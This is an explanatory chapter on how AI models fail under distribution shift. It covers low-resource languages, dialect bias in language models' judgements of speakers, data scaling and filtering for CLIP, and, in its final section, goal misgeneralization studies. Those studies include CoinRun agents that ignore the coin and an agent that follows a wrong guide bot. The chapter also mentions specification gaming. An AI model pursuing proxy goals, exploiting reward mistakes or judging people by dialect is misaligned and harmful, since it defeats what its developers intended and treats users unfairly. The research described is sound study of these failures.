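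Retrieval can find the name of a new prime minister, but it helps least when nobody has written the answer down, as with next week's river flow. A hospital whose mix of patients has changed would benefit more from recent records and a correction for the new base rates than from a search engine.

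## Dialects and languages with little training data

Retrieval depends on somebody having written the answer down, and speakers of many languages have put very little text online. Languages with little text or other data for training models are called low-resource. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data it has. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, reports each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and 0.038 percent of the pages, while Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.010 percent, because the web in the Philippines is mostly in English.

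A dialect shares most of its vocabulary with a standard variety that is common in the training data, but people write the dialect less often than they speak it. Editors and spelling checkers often standardize it, and filters may remove it as bad or offensive English. A model may therefore misread a sentence even when every word in it is common in the training data. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, but a model trained mostly on standard English may treat it as a mistake for "she is working".

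### Why small languages do worse

The most obvious cause is a lack of documents. English accounts for 41 percent of Common Crawl pages and Fijian for about 0.0001 percent. A billion such pages would include about 410 million in English and 1,000 in Fijian, and those 1,000 may never mention a particular disease or legal term. (These shares probably understate languages in non-Latin scripts, which language-identification software often misses.)

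Tokenizers add to the cost. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the pieces that a model processes. It gives common strings their own token, so "hospital" may be a single token while a Khmer word of similar length breaks into many. Burkert and colleagues compared languages using the ratio

relative cost = English characters per token / characters per token in the other language

If a token covers 4.4 characters of English on average but only 2 of Khmer, Khmer needs 2.2 times as many tokens per character. This ratio was 2.2 for Khmer and 3.4 for Tigrinya with Google's tokenizer, but reached 10 to 13 for the same languages with Mistral's and NVIDIA's. Providers charge by the token and limit prompts by the token, so the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one tokenizer as with another. Comparisons between scripts are rougher because a Chinese character conveys more than a Latin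 letter.

Transfer from related languages can make up for some missing text. Nepali and Hindi share a script and many words, so what a model learns from Hindi can help it with Nepali. Basque has no known relatives. But even languages with well-covered relatives still depend on their own data. In M-GATE, web share predicted translation quality about as well among Indo-European languages as among the others, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.84.

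Languages also compete for a model's limited capacity. If a share p of the training text is in each language, training minimises

L = Σ p × (loss on that language)

If the training data keeps the web's proportions, reducing the loss on Fijian from 4 to 2 would lower the overall loss L by only 0.000002. Reducing the loss on English by 0.000005 would lower L by the same amount, so training puts little pressure on the model to use capacity for Fijian. A larger model can learn both languages with less of a trade-off. Developers can also repeat Fijian pages to raise their share, but with a fixed training budget the model then trains on less other text.

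Much of post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, is in English. A model might learn from English examples to ask about allergies before suggesting a medicine, but do so less reliably in Wolof. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that post-trained models did worse than their base versions on a test of linguistic ability, and that the loss was greater in languages with less data. This result is consistent with English post-training carrying over poorly to other languages, but it does not show that the language of the post-training examples caused the loss.

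### Current scores beside English

On multiple-choice questions, the best models now score almost as well in the languages that developers usually report as they do in English. Global-MMLU is a 42-language version of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports Claude models' scores on this test as percentages of their English scores.

| Score relative to English (%) | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
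|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Relative scores can make a gap look small. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90 percent in English, it would score 78.3 percent in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10 to 21.7 percent.

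An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gave 80.3 percent as the best result for Yoruba. The best result in still older Anthropic figures, which used the same translation of MMLU, was 78.9 percent. The models have probably improved since the earlier version, but the test has changed too. The new figures use a different translation and let the models reason at maximum effort.

The gap is much wider when a model has to write the language. Burkert and colleagues measured this with round-trip translation:

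1. The model translates an English sentence into another language.
2. In a separate request, the same model translates the result back into English.
3. Three small language models compare the two English sentences and score how much of the meaning survived.

The table gives average scores for all the models tested on the 50 hardest sentences, where 1 means that the meaning survived completely.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages (%) | Translation score |
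|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 0.88 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 | 0.87 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003 | about 0.74 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Quechua (Cusco-Collao) | Under 1 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

Across 29 languages, the score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of web share. Maltese did much better than its share would predict. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official EU language, which brings carefully translated documents and steady investment. A small amount of good parallel text may therefore help more than its volume suggests.

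The judges' average scores correlated well (0.78) with those of three professional linguists. However, a round trip cannot show which direction failed, and errors in the two directions sometimes cancel out. Some language pairs are also harder to translate between, whatever the model.

This gap is narrowing. Between the oldest models in M-GATE (May 2024) and the newest (June 2026), the average score for the ten languages with the least data rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on these languages. For languages with plenty of data, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because there was little room for improvement.

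In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, the 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 scored 98.6 percent in the languages with the most data and 66.7 percent in those with little or none. Guessing would score 50 percent. Scores varied far more in the second group, so its average is a poor estimate for any one language.

*AfroBench* (2023), which covers 64 African languages, reports that models do much worse in these languages than in English. The gap is smaller for closed models such as GPT-4o than for open ones, but all the general models did worse than models fine-tuned for the tasks. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), all nine models did better in English than in African languages on average. They did best in Swahili, which had the most data of the 14 African languages compared, and worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo.

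Fluent writing can make a model's errors harder for readers to notice. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Accuracy was 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, but the answers were still fluent.

### Do translated tests measure the language?

Translation errors can make a model look worse at a language than it is. Suppose a model scores 90 percent in English, and 2 percent of the translated questions are so garbled that it can only guess among four answers. Its expected score on those questions falls from 90 to 25 percent, which lowers its overall score by 1.3 points. That leaves it with 98.6 percent of its English score, almost exactly Fable 5.2's result for Yoruba. Translation errors could therefore explain all of Fable 5.2's remaining gap, but they can't easily explain Haiku 5.5's much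 larger one, since both models answered the same questions.

Translated tests can overstate how much a model knows about the places where a language is spoken. A question about American law is still about American law when translated into Yoruba, and a model that learned the answer in English may get it right while knowing little about Nigerian law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) aims to address both cultural and linguistic bias in translated tests. The same concerns apply to *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which extends a harder version of MMLU to 29 languages.

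In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested what popular multilingual benchmarks measure. They compared six versions of three open models on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics test, and INCLUDE, which uses questions written in each language about regional knowledge. The models' ranking on MT-AIME24 closely matched their ranking on an English mathematics test (correlation 0.94). The correlation between INCLUDE and an English knowledge test was 0.83. Neither multilingual benchmark predicted which models users preferred on LMArena, a site where people compare answers.

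When one model's errors were sorted by hand in 11 languages, every error in French, Russian and Thai on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96 percent of the errors in Bengali and Chinese came from missing or wrong knowledge. Using questions originally written in each language therefore avoids translation errors, but a knowledge test still measures knowledge rather than language ability. Missing local knowledge is still a real failure for a person asking about local law, even if the model understood the question.

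Scores on the paper's own round-trip translation test had a correlation of 0.94 with user preferences. But this comparison covered only six model versions and seven languages with plenty of data, so it does not establish how well the test predicts usefulness in Wolof or Fijian. On low-resource languages, open models scored below 50 on a quality scale where anything under 80 calls for human review. Each text passed through a chain of languages before returning to English, so errors could accumulate, and the score for a single language would probably be higher.

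### Does translating into English first close the gap?

If a model knows the answer in English, it could translate the question, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Beibitkhan tested a similar approach by telling models to reason in English first. This raised the accuracy of models built for two languages by 2.2 to 4.3 points but did not help models trained mainly on English. The largest gain is less than a third of the gap and amounts to about two more correct answers in a set of 50 questions.

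The gains may be small partly because models already reason in English without being told to. When Skorobogat and colleagues examined models' written reasoning, it was almost always in English, even when the final answer was in another language.

Translating a question into English before answering it also depends on the model's ability to translate, which is weakest for languages with little training data. If the model loses most of a Fijian question's meaning, it will answer a different question, even if the answer is in good English. A separate translation system could help where it translates better than the model, and the strong results of fine-tuned models in AfroBench suggest that such systems sometimes exist. But translation cannot supply local facts that are missing from English text.

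### Understanding a dialect and judging its speakers

A model can misinterpret text written in a dialect, or interpret it correctly and still produce a response biased against the writer. Improving comprehension does not necessarily reduce this bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with ten varieties of English, in which GPT-4 understood users better than its predecessor, but native speakers rated its responses as more stereotyping, by 18 percentage points.

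Models also write dialects poorly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to use too few of the dialect's grammatical features and to fill the text with stereotyped content in an unusually cheerful tone.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a paper in *Nature*, separated judgement from content. Their method adapts an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people listen to speakers of different dialects and rate their character:

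1. Take 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English.
2. Insert each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be".
3. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after the two versions.

The prompts do not mention race and the two versions have the same meaning, so a consistent difference must come from the dialect. The study also used unmatched tweets, which are more realistic because speakers of different dialects often write about different things, and the results were similar overall.

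They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials, the defendant's text was the only evidence:

| Model's decision (%) | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
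| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7 | 62.1 |
| Death rather than life for murder | 27.7 | 22.8 |

A fair judge would have no reason to treat the two versions differently. The rates are averages that include old models such as GPT-2, which nobody built for legal decisions, so they do not estimate what a current system would do.

Larger models processed African American English better but had stronger negative associations with it. When prompts named African Americans instead of using the dialect, larger models showed less prejudice. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 each came in several sizes trained on the same data, so this is better evidence about the effect of size than most comparisons between models, although the overall trend combines results across these families.

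One plausible explanation is that a larger model learns more from the web, including both how the dialect works and what people say about its speakers. The link between the dialect and bad character would then be a spurious correlation, like the one between cows and grass.

Training on human feedback did not solve the problem either. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives associated with African Americans when they were explicitly named rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. For adjectives associated with the dialect, the average rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance.

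### Later tests of dialect bias

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5, matched texts in the two dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The share of "yes" answers was lower for African American English by an average of 77 percentage points on whether the text had a professional tone, 69 points on whether it suggested an educated speaker, and 31 points on whether the speaker was hireable.

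The result for professional tone is the least surprising, because many people use "professional" to mean close to standard English. More important, all 19 models rated the speakers as less hireable, and 16 rated them as less intelligent. But the test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed by systematically applying dialect features. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in texts with more of these features, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary writing.

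Törnberg also varied only people's names, and all 19 models rated those with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than those with typically white names. A company that checked its hiring system only by changing names would miss the bias against the dialect, and might even conclude that the system favoured Black applicants.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the same collection of tweets on 12 traits. The gaps between ratings of the two dialect versions grew when the models were given both together, as they might be when ranking job applicants, although this did not happen consistently in other versions of Llama. Naming the dialect widened the gaps further.

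That last result seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more positive when the prompt named African Americans. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet and asked about its content. A model can learn to describe a group positively and still rate its dialect poorly. However, in *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model tested had negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named them.

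Abdullah and Orji extended the test to Nigeria. They scored ten open models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, using adjectives relevant to choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, they calculated

q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard American English)

so a q of 0.18 means that the dialect makes the adjective about 20 percent more likely. The table gives the average for negative adjectives, along with perplexity (lower is better).

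| Variety | Perplexity | Average q for negative adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Standard English | 45.8 | −0.167 |
| Standard American English | 70.7 | 0 (by definition) |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195.0 | 0.123 |
| African American English | 242.7 | 0.154 |

The models favoured Nigerian Standard English over standard American English on this measure, so they were not just responding to signs that the speaker was Nigerian. The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those of trivial changes such as whether a person likes red or blue. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

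Perplexity and q have a correlation of 0.92, which might suggest that poor comprehension of a dialect causes models to judge its speakers harshly. But this correlation rests on the four points in the table, and a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Poor comprehension may explain some of the results for Nigerian Pidgin, which made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate. It does not explain the results for African American English well, since larger models in Hofmann and colleagues' study understood the dialect better and were more prejudiced. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain their results.

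Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gaps for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but did not do so consistently when they were given the two versions side by side.

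## How much data a rare group needs and what filtering removes

Models translate better into languages with a larger share of the web, and they recognise common objects better than rare ones. If a gap exists because the training data has too few examples of the rare group, a larger web collection should help, because it contains more of them. How much it helps depends on how accuracy rises with the number of examples.

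### Accuracy and the number of examples

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this relation for 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth". They tested 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. The pretraining data came from five collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They counted each concept in three steps:

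1. Search the captions for the concept's name.
2. Use an image-tagging model to find the images that show it.
3. Count only the pairs in which both the caption and the image contain it.

The third step matters because the caption and the image shared no concept in 5 to 36 percent of pairs, depending on the collection.

Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples of a concept, so each tenfold increase in examples went with a similar gain. This pattern appeared in all 16 main comparisons, which covered different model designs, data collections and tasks. However, the trend lines connect averages over concepts with similar counts, so they predict accuracy on any single concept less well than they appear to.

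Two controls support the result. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions. Concepts that are rare on the web need not be rare in the artificial set, which makes it less likely that rare concepts score badly only because they are hard to recognise.

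More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections, relative to the size of the collections. Concept counts correlated between collections at 0.63 to 0.97, so the collections tended to lack the same concepts. Another crawl of the web would probably have similar gaps.

To test the rarest concepts, the researchers gathered 130,000 images covering 290 of them, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may be because many rare species look like more common ones and are harder to identify. Among the higher-capacity models, accuracy on the rare concepts rose by 1.58 points for each point gained on ImageNet, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

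### Combinations of common things

A count of kettles includes electric kettles on worktops and blackened ones over fires. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) looks at combinations instead. Its measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

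PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If kettles and campfires each appear in one caption per thousand, they would appear together by chance in one per million. If they actually appear together in one per 100,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 10.

CLIP's accuracy on artificial images of 200,000 pairs of concepts had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, with an 18-point gap. A correlation this high probably describes averages over many pairs. Larger models gained little.

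Counts of single objects are still useful. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) used them to predict how well CLIP retrieves images of objects that never appeared together in pretraining. A developer who wants to know whether a model will recognise a kettle over a fire therefore needs both counts.

### What more web data would cost

The straight-line relation has a discouraging consequence for rare groups. Let f be the share of images that show a concept, N the total number of images, and g the gain from each tenfold increase in examples. Then

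accuracy = a + g × log₁₀(f × N)

where a is a constant. For two concepts with shares f₁ and f₂ and the same a and g, the difference in accuracy is

g × log₁₀(f₁ / f₂)

N cancels out, so adding more web data in the same proportions raises both accuracies but leaves the gap unchanged until accuracy on the common concept nears 100 percent and can't rise much further.

The following figures are invented. One concept appears once per thousand images and another once per million, and g is 8 points.

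| | Total images | Images of the common concept | Images of the rare concept | Accuracy, common (%) | Accuracy, rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 74 | 50 |
| 1,000 times as much web data | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million | 98 | 74 |
| Rare concept collected directly | 1.001 billion | 1 million | 1 million | 74 | 74 |

Bringing the rare concept up to 74 percent takes either 999 billion more web images or 999,000 more images of the concept itself, a million times fewer. Direct collection also removes the gap. The first 9,000 directly collected images add 8 points, the next 90,000 add another 8, and the last 900,000 add the final 8, so a developer with a small budget would get a third of the benefit from less than 1 percent of the images.

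The example assumes that adding images causes the gain, which a correlation across concepts cannot establish. It also assumes that every image is equally useful. Carefully chosen images may help more, as the gains from retraining a model's last layer on Dollar Street suggest.

### A test with 100 billion images

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this prediction in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion captioned web images and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so models given a smaller subset saw the same images more than once. The table shows the difference in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street.

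| Income gap (points) | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Middle model | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Largest model | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The paper concludes that scaling the data reduces such disparities, which is true for the smallest model, and for regional gaps on GeoDE in all three models between 10 and 100 billion images. For the two larger models, a hundredfold increase in distinct images left the income gap on Dollar Street almost unchanged, as the formula would predict. This does not prove the formula, because awkward labels may also keep the gap from shrinking.

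Wang and colleagues also report that increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion images significantly improved scores on tests of cultural diversity, but not on standard Western benchmarks. Most of the improvement was in guessing where a photograph was taken. On Dollar Street, the largest model's error rate for this task fell from 59.1 to 53.7 percent, while its error rate for naming objects fell only from 48.6 to 47.4 percent.

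### How a filter removes rare groups

Developers usually filter the data they collect before training, because many captions are file names or advertisements. A common filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its caption, then discards the images with low scores. CLIP tends to give photographs from poor homes low scores even when their labels are correct. The filter is therefore likely to discard many good examples of what CLIP recognises poorly, and a model trained on the remaining data then has the same weakness.

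Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter keeps 40 percent of ordinary images but only 10 percent of those showing kitchens with open fires. If these kitchens made up one image in 1,000 before filtering, they make up about one in 4,000 afterwards. At 8 points per tenfold change in the number of examples, losing these images lowers performance by 3.2 points on ordinary images and 8 points on the kitchens. Cleaner captions could easily make up for the 3.2-point loss but might not make up for the 8-point loss.

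Wang and colleagues compared two filters with a random sample of English data, keeping 5 billion pairs each time. The CLIP filter gave the best results on Western benchmarks, but the filtered sets did worse on cultural diversity. A filter the researchers trained on their own web data had the same drawback, so the problem is not limited to CLIP. In *Multimodal Data Foundation at Industry Scale*, a talk about image data at Meta, Xu and Li describe the effect of filters as "short-term gains, long-term bottlenecks".

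### Keeping only English captions

Caption language is another common filter. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained on 10 billion pairs from Google's WebLI collection, with three models for each of three versions: English captions only, captions in all languages, and all captions translated into English. In the landmark test, models must name 884 places around the world.

| Accuracy (%) | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
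|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only models mistook some foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower. They also scored highest on ImageNet, so a developer who chose data by ImageNet accuracy would pick the version that does worst on the other three tests.

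The gain on Dollar Street depends on translating the captions. Without translation, the worldwide data added only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Translation probably helps because the test's labels are in English, and a model can learn more easily from a photograph of a Brazilian stove if the caption contains the word "stove".

The gap between income groups also changed more than the average did. The English-only models scored 29.9 percent for homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4 percent for the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. Some of this reduction may have come from lower accuracy for rich homes, since accuracy fell on photographs from Europe and North America.

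Much of the trade-off with ImageNet is avoidable:

| Training schedule | ImageNet (%) | Landmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4 | 43.8 |
| Worldwide for five-sixths, then English | 70.3 | 45.9 |
| English for five-sixths, then worldwide | 68.5 | 46.2 |
| Equal mixture throughout | 69.7 | 48.3 |

A short period of English training at the end restored almost all of the ImageNet accuracy and kept some of the gain on landmarks. The equal mixture lost 0.7 points on ImageNet and gained 4.5 on landmarks, but it requires training a new model from scratch, which Pouget and colleagues estimate takes more than 12 times as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

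### Worldwide training sets since 2025

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, built a training set that covers more than 300 languages and does not use another model to judge quality. It limits common concepts instead:

1. Identify the language of each caption.
2. Match the caption against a list of concepts in that language, drawn mainly from Wikipedia.
3. Count the matches for each concept.
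4. Keep every pair that matches a rare concept. Keep a pair that matches a common one with probability t / count, where t is a threshold for that language.

An earlier English version used a threshold of 170,000, at which a concept with 17 million matches keeps about one in 100 of them and a concept with 5,000 keeps them all. The threshold has to vary by language because a number of matches that is rare in English could be that of the most common concept in a small language.

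| Largest model | ImageNet (%) | Landmarks (%) | Dollar Street (%) | GeoDE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 13 billion pairs seen | 80.4 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 93.4 |
| Worldwide, 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide, 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 | 37.9 | 93.4 |

At the same number of pairs, worldwide data added 13 points on landmarks and none on Dollar Street. Captions probably name famous buildings far more often than kitchen stoves, so removing the language filter recovers many images of landmarks but few of stoves. The paper doesn't report results by income, so the average could hide an improvement in the poorest homes.

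ImageNet accuracy recovered only when the model was also trained on more than twice as many pairs, which kept the number of English pairs constant. Even then, the next smaller model lost 0.7 points on ImageNet. Worldwide data also doesn't protect against shortcuts. In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison, the model that did well on ImageNet but badly on the worst UrbanCars group was a "worldwide" one.

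Other developers are building datasets for particular languages. In *Chitrakshara*, Khan, Faraz and colleagues (2026) extracted 193 million images with surrounding text in 11 Indian languages from Common Crawl, along with 44 million captioned images. *DanQing* (2026) presents a new Chinese dataset and notes that earlier Chinese datasets, with 100 to 250 million images, trail English ones in size and quality.

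### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2022, it was unclear whether CLIP's training data contributed to its robustness at all. CLIP also differed from earlier models in its training objective, its use of written prompts and its learning from captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

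Researchers found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. The researchers also ran the opposite test on 15 million captioned Flickr images. A model that learned from the images alone, then from simple labels for about a ninth of them, was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as one trained on all the captions (35.7 against 37.9 percent) and had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts or the training objective made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the amount of data as the explanation for CLIP's robustness.

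Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters, but they did not isolate diversity, because the Flickr set also differs from ImageNet in many other ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later gave a more specific explanation for sketches and paintings, finding that much of CLIP's accuracy on them came from similar artwork in its training data.

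### Mixing sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, each with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs. No source produced the most robust model on every test. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the greatest effective robustness to unusual poses and backgrounds. If diversity helps, combining several sources should give a model the strengths of each.

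Models trained on a mix of 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION did not combine these strengths. Their effective robustness fell between the levels for the two sources alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result, so doubling the data did not make up for the dilution. Averaging the outputs of two models trained separately on the two sources gave the same effective robustness as mixing the data, so developers can forecast the effect of a mixture without training a model on it.

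This result concerns effective robustness, and the larger mixture can still be more accurate. Dilution can also do very little harm, as when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced some of their training photographs with artwork. A mixture works well when it adds something that was missing and keeps enough of everything else.

### Size, diversity and balance

Size is the number of examples in a dataset. Diversity is the range of things they show, and balance is how evenly the examples are spread across those things. Web collections usually become more diverse as they grow, but they remain unbalanced.

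*NLLB-CLIP* (2023) trained a model on a small dataset with equal numbers of captions in common and rare languages. The model beat existing ones at finding images from descriptions in languages with little data. The paper attributes this mainly to the balanced data, although the model also had a new text encoder.

Wang and colleagues repeated examples from seven languages in a large dataset until each language made up 1 percent of the training data. For Maori, which made up 0.001 percent of the raw data, that is a thousandfold increase. Retrieval improved considerably in the seven languages and worsened slightly in the others.

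A small invented example with photographs of stoves separates the three properties:

| Set | Electric | Gas | Charcoal | Wood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| B | 4,950 | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 10,000 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |

Set A is by far the largest and has equal numbers of two kinds of stove, but no charcoal or wood stoves. Set B covers all four kinds very unevenly. Set C is the smallest, yet it has ten times as many charcoal stoves as B. If each tenfold increase in examples adds 8 points, a model trained on C would score 8 points higher on charcoal stoves than one trained on B, and 24 points lower on electric stoves than one trained on A.

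Counting each charcoal and wood photograph in B 99 times would balance it but add no new stoves. If all 50 charcoal stoves came from one village, the model might learn to recognise the village. Weighting cannot help A, which needs new photographs.

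## What these gaps suggest about the goals AI systems learn

If a model's training photographs include no charcoal stoves, they do not determine how it will respond to a photograph of one. Training can leave a system's goal undetermined in a similar way. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training example, the examples cannot show which one the system has learned, and the difference appears only when conditions change.

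In goal misgeneralization, a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the goal its developers intended. A delivery robot that opens an unfamiliar door but takes the parcel to the previous customer's address is still capable but has the wrong goal, whereas a robot that gets stuck at the door has lost some of its capability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outcomes of an agent's actions.

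This can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids monsters and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right end of every training level, next to a wall. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them with the coin in random places.

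The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In the training levels, a reward for reaching the end would have been identical to the actual reward for reaching the coin, so the rewards did not favor pursuing the coin over running to the end.

Langosco and colleagues also made the wall permeable to test whether the agents were heading for it. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

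Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment on 50,000 test levels and compared the agent with a policy that chose randomly among three rightward moves.

| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| ACE, no human choice | 65.42 |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.70 |

The standard agent's small advantage over random moves probably comes from avoiding monsters and obstacles. ACE, a proprietary method from the researchers' company, Aligned AI, uses unlabelled images from test levels to form two guesses about the reward. A person can then choose between them.

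More varied training also helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a few exceptions are not always enough. In a maze game, agents trained to find cheese placed at random within one corner region kept using the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

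Shah and colleagues give an example that nobody designed to produce the failure. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, an expert bot often visits them in that order, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, collected repeated penalties, and did much worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

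This is goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition because the agent's behaviour fitted a different goal even though the agent could still do the intended task or quickly learn to. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

### From unsolved shifts to goals

The gaps in earlier sections suggest an argument about goals:

1. Training often rewards an intended goal and a proxy, such as the coin and the end of the level, alike.
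2. Where training does not distinguish between them, pretraining influences which one the model pursues.
3. Where training favours the proxy, pretraining does not reliably remove that bias.
4. More pretraining alone therefore need not produce the intended goal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the reference data. The second and third steps apply this rule to goals instead of labels. Pretraining may still often favour the intended goal, and the conclusion includes no estimate of how often it will not.

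### Shortcuts in reward models

CoinRun is weak evidence that training often rewards a proxy, because the researchers deliberately put the coin at the end. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were also deliberate and so show little about how common the problem is.

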